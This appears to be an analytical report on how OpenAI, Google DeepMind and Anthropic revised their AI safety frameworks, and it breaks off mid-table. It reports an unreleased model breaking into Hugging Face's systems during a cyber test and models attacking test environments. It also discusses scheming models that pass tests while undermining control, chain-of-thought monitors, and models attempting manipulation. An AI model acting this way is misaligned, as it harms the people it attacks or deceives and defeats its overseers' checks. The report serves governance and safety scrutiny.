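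Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, told Fortune that OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian societies. Some of those harms would be too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm even if they were common, because the definition covers single disasters much better than large numbers of small injuries.

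Persuasive AI can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. These benefits make persuasion harder to regulate than help with making a nerve agent, though AI capabilities in biology and cybersecurity also have good uses, and OpenAI still tracks both.

### Changes missing from the changelog

Adler found a change concerning fine-tuning that OpenAI hadn't listed. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow set of examples. Testers can fine-tune a model to be good at something harmful, such as weapons work, to find out how dangerous it could become if someone did this on purpose.

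In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on base models and on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards added. In Version 2, OpenAI wrote that testing should depend on how much access it expects an attacker to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI does not release the weights of most of its models, so in most cases the promise no longer applies.

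According to the changelog's entry on this part of the framework, OpenAI was providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and would consider a range of techniques. Readers could not tell from the entry that OpenAI had dropped a requirement. Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated. Goldman and Kahn reported his criticism without any reply from OpenAI.

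One argument for the new rule is that people who can reach a model only through OpenAI's servers can't fine-tune it unless OpenAI offers that service. Version 2 lists the introduction of fine-tuning as a change that can require new tests, and OpenAI still promises to test a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. But someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model however they liked, and OpenAI considers theft a serious enough risk to require security against it for any model at High.

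The edit may not have changed what OpenAI did. Adler's *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, written while the old promise was still in force, praised OpenAI as the only company to make it but found limited evidence that OpenAI was keeping it. Stein-Perlman wrote more bluntly that OpenAI had "ignored the 'fine-tuned' part". If they are right, OpenAI deleted a promise it wasn't keeping. That would make the document more accurate, but outsiders can no longer hold the company to the better standard.

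Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete. Sorting the main edits by the disclosure scale used for trackers' findings confirms that it was.

| Change in Version 2 | Effect on the framework | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion dropped | Looser | Explained |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons demoted | Looser | Explained |
| Model autonomy split | Mixed | Explained |
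| Low and Medium levels removed | Little practical effect | Explained |
| Yearly safety drills given lower priority | Looser | Explained, as a shift to continuous testing |
| Search for unknown unknowns dropped | Looser | Unlisted |
| Tests of fine-tuned versions mostly dropped | Looser | Unlisted |
| Independent audits of test results made optional | Looser | Unlisted |
| Help for untrained people moved from Critical to High for biological and chemical weapons | Looser | Unlisted |
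| Critical cyber threshold made easier to reach | Stricter | Unlisted |

OpenAI was open about changing its list of domains but much less open about changing how it tests. The changes on audits followed the same pattern as those on fine-tuning. In the beta, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Under Version 2, outsiders test a model if OpenAI decides that the release warrants it. Stein-Perlman called the new wording "weaker but more honest" because he thought OpenAI had ignored the old commitment as well.

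He had mixed views on the revision as a whole. He agreed with dropping persuasion, though manipulation and deception by models worried him somewhat. He thought Version 2 was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. The beta had one sentence on models that act against their developers' wishes, whereas Version 2 covers this risk even when only OpenAI's own staff are using the model.

His main complaint was that OpenAI never says how sure it has to be that a safeguard works. OpenAI also accepts good behaviour in tests as possible evidence that a model is safe, though a scheming model could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. He found it unclear whether High cyber ability alone triggers the safeguards against misalignment or whether the model must also be able to act autonomously for long periods. The same ambiguity came up again in the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

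### The clause about rivals

Under a new section in Version 2, OpenAI may also lower its requirements in a risk domain if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that domain and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

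The reasoning is about marginal risk. Refusing to help with a cyberattack prevents little harm if anyone can already get that help from a rival's model. Mowshowitz accepted this and liked the requirement to make a public statement. But he thought a company could use the clause as an excuse when the rival's model is much less capable than its own, and that two companies could each claim the other was reckless. He wanted OpenAI to name the rival and have a trusted third party compare the safeguards.

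Stein-Perlman thought the clause was good. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he thought a promise to say so publicly and share evidence was better than no promise. He also suggested the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit its safeguards were inadequate.

Others saw the clause as the start of a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the company was in effect admitting that nothing it says about AI safety is "carved in stone". OpenAI can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, but the clause at least sets conditions for one way of loosening it.

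### From the announcement to the headline

OpenAI first disclosed the change in its own post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it said it would handle persuasion risks "outside the Preparedness Framework". Researchers then argued about the new version on social media, where several praised OpenAI for clearer categories and for its attention to new threats such as autonomous replication. Fortune published its story the next afternoon.

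In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework. Fortune's headline, that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk", is easy to misread because Critical is the name of a level in the framework, and OpenAI had never rated a model Critical for persuasion. Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI had said it would stop assessing models for persuasion before release. OpenAI's documents don't state this, although it is fair to infer that nothing in the framework now requires those assessments.

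The story was less accurate on release decisions. It said that OpenAI was now willing to release "high risk" models that have safeguards, whereas before it would not release anything above Medium. But the old limit applied to the score after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a powerful model if safeguards brought its score down to Medium or lower. Mowshowitz, a critic of the new version, concluded that this was "not a functional change". Goldman and Kahn also quoted the announcement's sentence about rivals without the conditions that follow it.

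The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* covered the same announcement under a much more neutral headline, and mentioned that OpenAI would adjust its requirements only if overall risk did not rise. Each headline accurately describes part of the document. Fortune's was about what OpenAI had removed, which a company is less likely to advertise.

Adler's finding got one paragraph in the middle of Fortune's story. It was the only item in the story that depended on closely comparing the old and new texts, and it was harder to explain than propaganda and elections. The headline covered the change OpenAI had announced, so readers who saw only the headline missed the unannounced change Adler had found.

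Several people quoted in the story doubted OpenAI's motives. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Persuasion fits that description, since it was one level below the point at which OpenAI would have had to act. But biological risk was also rising, and OpenAI kept tracking it. Neither version of the framework shows whether commercial pressure played a part.

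### Astra and the promised rewrite

OpenAI has since partly reinstated persuasion by listing harmful manipulation in a separate document, written to meet legal requirements. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Several safety experts said that OpenAI's models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold already, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a different model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing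 cyber capabilities* (2026) was the first to report this, and added that OpenAI was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. It also described most of the framework as dating back to 2023, which overlooks how much OpenAI had rewritten in 2025.

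On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level in any domain. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in expert-led tests Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also worked its way from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra could do such things across many well-protected systems, which meets the cyber threshold in Version 2, as edited in 2025. Under the 2023 wording, Astra would have had to show the same for all software, or qualify through the framework's other route to Critical by planning and carrying out a novel attack from only a high-level goal.

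In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release under the existing framework. It based this judgment on its own protections and did not invoke the clause about rivals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

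In Version 2, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It did not promise to do so, and the expectation turned out to be wrong, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical while Version 2 was still in force.

The rule for models at Critical is firmer, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when the rule began to apply, since OpenAI didn't confirm the rating until September, and on whether describing safeguards in a blog post amounts to setting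 a standard. Version 2 lists security controls for High but not for Critical.

OpenAI appears not to have published a third version of its framework by early December 2026. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post about its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. In version 2, OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but a review doesn't have to produce a new version.

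## Google DeepMind's changes to its list of critical capabilities

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, Google DeepMind added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, to its own framework. The company announced its additions prominently. It has also dropped one risk domain and several thresholds, but it mentioned almost none of these cuts in its announcements.

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* on 17 May 2024. It set Critical Capability Levels, the company's name for capability thresholds, in four domains. Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025 and Version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. In July 2026, the newest version on the company's list was Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

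| Risk domain | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | One threshold | Dropped | Absent | Absent |
| Biological weapons, later all CBRN | Two thresholds | One threshold | One threshold | One threshold, plus a lower "tracked" one |
| Cyberattack | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One threshold | One threshold |
| Machine-learning research | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Two thresholds, in a domain shared with misalignment |
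| Deceptive alignment, later misalignment | Future work | Two exploratory thresholds | Two "illustrative" thresholds | One "tracked" threshold, in the shared domain |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Absent | One exploratory threshold | One exploratory threshold |

### The autonomy domain

In version 1.0, a model reached the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them "to run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google DeepMind was thinking of misuse, since someone could give such a model a harmful task and it could expand without running short of money or computers.

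Version 2.0 dropped the autonomy domain. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that its misalignment section now covered "most of the advanced risk". For misuse, its threat models suggested that a model with autonomy capabilities would need only fairly modest security and no heightened deployment safeguards.

The new section doesn't cover everything the old domain did. It deals with models that can evade human oversight, so a model that could rent servers and copy itself but was bad at hiding it would reach the old threshold but neither of the new ones. The case for leaving out such a model has to rest on the argument about misuse, and Google DeepMind didn't publish the threat models behind that argument. The security level it called adequate is also the one it recommended for weapons and cyberattacks, which it kept on the list, so modest security needs can't be the whole reason it dropped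 autonomy.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2.0, doesn't mention the removal. The list of changes at the end of the framework, which gives the date of version 1.0 and notes a corrected link, doesn't mention it either. On the disclosure scale, the removal would count as unlisted, but that seems harsh, and "explained in a footnote" is a fairer description because the framework does give a reason there. OpenAI made a similar cut two months later, moving self-copying to a Research Category, and announced it.

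### Deceptive alignment

Version 1.0 listed misaligned AI as a subject for future work. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind added a section on deceptive alignment, by which it meant the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control". It said it didn't know how likely this was but wanted the field to prepare.

The section has two thresholds for *instrumental reasoning*, which is roughly a model's ability to work out what steps would serve its goals. A model reaches Level 1 when it is stealthy enough, and understands its own situation well enough, that the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The proposed safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model reaches Level 2 when monitoring is no longer enough, and Google DeepMind had no safeguard for that level.

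It did describe how a developer could argue that a model was safe. The developer could show that the model was below Level 1 or, failing that, run a "control evaluation", which tests whether the monitor would catch a model that was trying to misbehave.

Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought it was "nice" that the framework now covered deceptive alignment and control, but called the rest "not very commitment-y". Google DeepMind wrote that it "intend[s]" to evaluate its best models "regularly", and that it might adjust its security recommendations. Version 1.0 was more specific, which supports his criticism. In it, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines model size, data and better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. He conceded that the new section on deployment safeguards might be firmer. It allows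 general release only after an internal body approves a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk enough.

Stein-Perlman also thought the recommended security levels were low. Google DeepMind used a scale by the research organisation RAND that goes up to Level 5. The company recommended Level 2 for models at the weapons and cyber thresholds, Level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and Level 4 for models that can automate it. It chose Level 2 for weapons on the grounds that the people such a model would help most have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a more skilled group could steal the weights and post them online for anyone to use.

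In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the recommendation for all three misuse domains to "Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI writing in a personal capacity, counts this among the update's main improvements. The change partly meets the objection Stein-Perlman had raised fourteen months earlier.

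The deceptive alignment section was supposed to take over most of the risk from the autonomy domain. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind renamed it misalignment and labelled it "illustrative only". The company had called monitoring "an effective mitigation" in February, but now called it "one possible mitigation". It also removed the passage telling developers to build safety cases and run control evaluations, and attached no conditions for release to either of the section's thresholds.

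Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) gave a different impression in the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that the company had "expanded" the framework to address models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The framework did expand, but in the machine-learning research domain. Google DeepMind had treated models that speed up AI development mainly as something outsiders might misuse. It now counted misalignment as a danger there too, and required an approved safety case before large-scale use inside the company as well as before release.

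Version 3.1 merged the two domains. It kept Level 1 almost word for word as a *Tracked Capability Level*, a new kind of threshold for harm that is "significant" but less than severe. Reaching Level 1 has consequences again, because a model that does so must go through periodic risk assessments, and its release and high-risk internal use depend on the results. Version 3.1 also dropped Level 2, but the changelog mentions the merger and not this removal. The GovAI reviewer says the remaining threshold is arguably the most important tracked level to get right, and complains that it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

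### Harmful manipulation

Version 3.0 added the manipulation domain. Flynn and colleagues said it built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. The European Union's code of practice also lists harmful manipulation among its risks, though Flynn and colleagues didn't give that as a reason for the addition.

A model reaches the threshold if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

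This is narrower than it first looks, because changing people's beliefs doesn't count unless their behaviour changes too. The change must also come from interacting with the model, so mass-produced machine-written articles might not count, although OpenAI was worried about cheap mass persuasion in 2023. Google DeepMind doesn't list the high-stakes contexts in its framework or, unlike OpenAI, put a figure on severe harm.

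Google DeepMind and OpenAI reasoned rather similarly about manipulation but reached opposite conclusions. Google DeepMind set a threshold for it, but recommended only Level 2 security for a manipulative model because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI tracks only risks whose harm is instantaneous or irremediable, which was probably its best reason for dropping persuasion.

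Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. But it is more binding than the misalignment thresholds were in version 3.0, because a model that reached it would need an approved safety case before release, just like a model that reached the weapons threshold.

When version 3.0 came out, a company representative said the company had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the method. It measures how much a model uses manipulative cues in realistic conversations, and separately whether those conversations change people's attitudes and behaviour. Both measurements are needed because a model might try manipulative tricks that don't work. The paper also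 tests whether results hold across places and high-stakes subjects. It describes standards in this area as "still nascent".

Google DeepMind (2026) says that it bases its testing of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these evaluations. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

Gemini models have done poorly in outside tests of manipulation and persuasion. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios and scored each on 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of four models with clearly higher scores than the rest. More capable models tended to be more manipulative, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, which the researchers think may be due to how OpenAI trained it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, tested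 whether models will try to talk people into extreme positions. In August 2025, even the most cautious of four leading models tried in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics. The rate was close to zero for the later GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini got worse.

These tests measure what a model will attempt, not how it affects people, so they don't show that Gemini has reached the threshold. They do show that a company's list of domains reveals little about its models. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list and Google DeepMind had added manipulation, yet OpenAI's models behaved better on both tests.

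### Announced additions and unannounced cuts

The table sets out the main changes. Where Google DeepMind gave a reason, it is described above.

| Change | Type | Old wording | New wording | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (2.0) | Domain dropped | Model runs "additional copies of itself on hardware it rents" | None | Explained, in a footnote |
| Biosecurity (2.0) | Domain widened to CBRN, one threshold dropped | Helps a non-expert with "known biothreats", or an expert with "novel biothreats" | Helps "a low-resourced actor" cause "a mass casualty event" | Unlisted |
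| Deceptive alignment (2.0) | Domain added | "Misaligned AI" is future work | "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Explained |
| Harmful manipulation (3.0) | Domain added | None | Can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" | Explained |
| Cyber autonomy (3.0) | Threshold dropped | Can "drastically reduce the cost" of attacks on poorly defended organisations | None | Unlisted |
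| Machine-learning research (3.0) | Threshold made vaguer | AI progress speeds up, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | AI progress speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | Unlisted |
| Misalignment (3.0) | Domain demoted | Monitoring is "an effective mitigation" | Monitoring is "one possible mitigation" | Unlisted |
| Misalignment and machine-learning research (3.1) | Domains merged | Two domains | One domain | Listed but not explained |
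| Repeat testing (3.1) | Scope narrowed | After "a material increase in performance" | Only if the increase could also undermine the case that the risk is acceptable | Unlisted |

Flynn and colleagues said they had "sharpened" the definitions of the thresholds to identify the most critical threats. That could describe removing the cyber autonomy level, which concerned attacks on weakly defended targets, but readers could not tell from it that DeepMind had removed the level.

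Google DeepMind also cut a statement that isn't in the table because it applied to every domain. In version 1.0, the company "would" put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards weren't ready in time. In version 2.0, its response "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 has no such sentence. A model that reaches a misuse threshold still can't go on general release without an approved safety case, so the main loss is the explicit mention of a possible halt to development.

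Not every unlisted edit made the framework looser. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It removed that warning in version 3.0.

The press covered the additions well. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), on version 2.0, opened with models that might trick people into giving up control. For version 3.0, Axios led with resistance to shutdown, and iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* led with manipulation. Ars Technica's long article *DeepMind AI safety report explores the perils of "misaligned" AI* (Whitwam, 2025) put misalignment in its headline, although the company had just marked that section as illustrative. Axios noted that OpenAI had removed persuasiveness earlier that year but didn't mention that Google DeepMind had removed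 anything.

Google DeepMind's additions got about as much press attention as OpenAI's removal of persuasion, though the coverage was friendlier. Reporters missed the changes that Google DeepMind hadn't announced. They covered OpenAI in the same way, and the removal that made headlines was one OpenAI had explained itself. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework gave reporters less information than any other version. The GovAI reviewer notes that it was the only one without a press release, and Google DeepMind instead added a short note to its announcement from the previous September.

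### The Deep Think dispute

Version 3.0 was in force on 12 February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, the mode of Gemini 3 that spends more computation on reasoning through each problem. The ARC Prize Foundation verified the new score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, according to *A major update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoning mode* (2026), a forum post relaying Google's announcement. The Midas Project compared this score with Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%, which exaggerates how much the update itself achieved because some of the gap comes from the extra computation. The previous version of Deep Think would have been a better comparison.

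A gain of this size is very likely a "material increase in performance", which calls for a further risk assessment under version 3.0. But under the same section of the framework, Google need not repeat the steps of an assessment "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". Gallagher leaves this exception out of her account for The Midas Project. Google also committed in version 3.0 to make these assessments, but did not commit to publish them. The Midas Project had asked whether Google had *published* new evaluations, and Google could have answered no without breaking its framework.

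Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. It later said that it had also done further safety tests. The two answers are compatible, but Google did not say in the second whether the extra tests covered the framework's risk domains or what the results were.

Google had given a similar reply the year before. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety results. A spokesperson said on 2 April 2025 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published a card a week later. However, Google DeepMind had documented Deep Think separately before, in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August 2025.

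Gallagher's inference that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released with its own card a week later, is based on the timing. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, provides some support from outside The Midas Project, describing the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is stronger evidence of a link than the dates, but it is a trade reporter's summary, and two products can share a foundation without being the same model.

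If Gallagher is right, Google's first answer was wrong, which would be more serious than a late document but wouldn't prove that Google broke its framework. Version 3.0 requires an assessment whenever Google first releases a new frontier model, so Google's obligation depends largely on whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was a new model or a new version of an old one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls it "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series", which could mean either. If the additional evaluations covered the framework's domains, Google complied whether or not the model was new.

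Two months later Google rewrote the rule. In version 3.0, Google explained that it reassesses improved models because a big improvement may undermine the argument that their risks are acceptable. In version 3.1, it turned that reason into a second condition, so a further assessment is necessary only if performance has risen materially and Google believes that the rise could undermine the argument. Google could now agree that an update like Deep Think's was a huge improvement and still decide that it needed no full assessment.

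The changelog entry for this part of the framework reads "Included more detail on our risk management process". The GovAI reviewer found the new process clearer and didn't discuss the extra condition. There is no evidence that the dispute prompted the edit. Another edit in the same section could make a similar dispute less likely. Google now says it seeks to give models appropriate "inference compute" when it tests them for dangerous abilities. Deep Think uses extra computation of this kind, so tests of an ordinary Gemini model should give a better idea of what its Deep Think mode will be able to do.

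## Anthropic's changes to thresholds and security scope in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic helps outsiders follow its revisions by keeping old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on one web page, adding a changelog to each new version, and publishing redlines for some of them. Critics have still accused it of quietly weakening the policy, including in two disputes in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. The wording had changed in both cases, but Anthropic and its critics disagreed about what the changes meant.

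### Four versions of the policy

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. In version 1.0, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) used the levels to describe both models and the safeguards they needed. A chess program was ASL-1 and Claude 2 was ASL-2. A model would be ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

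Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 15 October 2024. It applied the term "ASL" only to sets of safeguards, no longer to models, and used capability thresholds to determine when a model needed a stricter set. The ASL-3 standard combines deployment safeguards against misuse with security safeguards against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic kept this structure in version 2.1 (31 March 2025) and version 2.2 (14 May 2025).

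| Risk domain | 1.0, September 2023 | 2.0, October 2024 | 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Part of a general misuse threshold | One threshold | Two thresholds |
| Cyberattack | Part of the same misuse threshold | Watched, with no threshold | Watched, with no threshold |
| Autonomous replication | One threshold | A "checkpoint" | A "checkpoint" |
| AI research | Part of an early sketch of ASL-4 | One threshold, with two ways to reach it | Two thresholds |
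| Persuasion | Absent | Left out, with a footnote saying why | Left out, with the same footnote |

The lower weapons threshold, CBRN-3, covers help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic assumes they have funding and up to a year, and compares what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The higher threshold, CBRN-4, covers help for state weapons programmes. A model reaches it if it can bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

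A model reaches AI R&D-4, the lower research threshold, if it could completely replace a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. AI R&D-5 is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of growth in effective compute, at the 2018–2024 rate, happening in one year. It estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year for leading models, the product of 4.2 for extra computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3, an informal guess, for improvements made after the main training. Two years of such growth would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to "~1000x".

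Anthropic never had a threshold for persuasion. In a footnote, it recognises the risk but calls the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. OpenAI therefore moved closer to Anthropic's position when it stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025.

### Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint

In version 1.0, Anthropic described unusually concrete tests for autonomous replication. It listed five sample tasks, each taking a human expert about two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that would steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a simple worm that would spread to poorly defended machines and keep running on them as an AI agent. The model had ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and one success counted as a pass. If it passed half the tasks, Anthropic would have to pause training unless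 the ASL-3 security measures were already in place.

Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks of the same length. Anthropic then starts testing for the AI research threshold and publishes an update on its progress. It also "aim[s]" to have met the ASL-3 security standard by then, or to be close to meeting it, but the policy does not require it to stop if it misses that aim.

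Anthropic listed the change in its changelog. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called this a downgrade and complained that Anthropic hadn't explained its reasoning. The complaint is partly right, because the changelog gives Anthropic's conclusion but not the analysis behind it.

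Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch noticed a related loss. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he pointed out that the old policy was about "containment", which covers a model escaping as well as being stolen, whereas the new one was only about security. He conceded that the old policy didn't really require protection against escape at ASL-3. He also wrote that, apart from a parenthetical note on replication, the new policy had nothing on scheming or on controlling misbehaving models. This is slightly too strong, because for a model at the AI research threshold, Anthropic expected to require a "strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals.

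Anthropic was the first to remove self-copying from its list of thresholds, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI followed in 2025. All three had come to think that their original thresholds were premature or too low. None of them published the full threat models behind the decision, so readers have to take that judgment largely on trust.

### Cyber capability without a threshold

In version 1.0, Anthropic named cyberattacks, alongside CBRN weapons, as a kind of misuse that could make a model ASL-3. It hadn't yet developed the tests, so the protection was mostly nominal. In version 2.0, it made "Cyber Operations" the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that need significant investigation. The entry covers models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of previously unknown flaws.

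Anthropic gave two reasons for not setting a threshold. It didn't yet know what level of ability should count or which safeguards should follow, and it thought stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary because the same abilities help defenders. This benefit to defenders is the main difference from weapons, where Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". For example, a software owner can fix a flaw that a model finds, but a model's help in making a nerve agent does little to protect the victims.

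The argument supports treating cyber differently, but it is a weaker reason for having no threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had cyber thresholds by October 2024, despite facing the same uncertainty. Without a threshold, Anthropic did not have to act on any test result. It promised to consult experts, consider limiting access to models with advanced cyber abilities and publish notable results, but it could run the tests before or after it released a model.

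Moving cyber was a demotion, and the changelog for version 2.0 doesn't mention it. Anthropic said the changelog described "the most notable changes", so it may not have considered the move notable. In the same version, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in future changelogs, which is a higher standard than the version 2.0 changelog met.

### Other rules that Anthropic relaxed in version 2.0

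Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called version 2.0 "a significant update" that was "more flexible and nuanced". Much of the flexibility was in testing. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months during fine-tuning and similar work, and it extended the interval to six months. It had also aimed for tests that would trigger while a model was still well short of the dangerous level, with a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to support it.

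Anthropic also published a list of the rules it had broken under version 1.0, and the list is now part of its version history (Anthropic (2026)). It had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

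A tracker comparing the two versions would have found the longer interval and the missing buffer, but not that Anthropic had failed to meet the old rules. Anthropic's admission that it had failed makes the changes look worse, because the company relaxed rules it had just broken. But the admission also makes the stated reason more believable. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to test often instead of testing well, which is consistent with a team overrunning by three days to improve its tests.

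Anthropic was less frank about theft by governments. Under version 1.0, ASL-3 security had to ensure that states could not steal a model "without significant expense". Version 2.0 excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic from the ASL-3 standard, but still covered states that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had "clarified" which attackers were in scope, but the old text was clear enough, and the new text set a weaker requirement.

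Anthropic made a similar change in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which split the AI research threshold in two. In version 2.0, it had required at least ASL-3 security for any model at the threshold and said it expected to need a higher standard that would stop theft by states. In version 2.1, it made that higher standard the minimum for AI R&D-5, but for AI R&D-4 it required only ASL-3 and dropped the expectation of anything higher. The changelog describes this as "additional detail" on the safeguards, but it made the policy stricter for AI R&D-5 and looser for AI R&D-4, which models will reach sooner.

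### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, six weeks after version 2.1. Its one substantive change was to a footnote about employees who might steal a model's weights. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model released under the ASL-3 standard.

| | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
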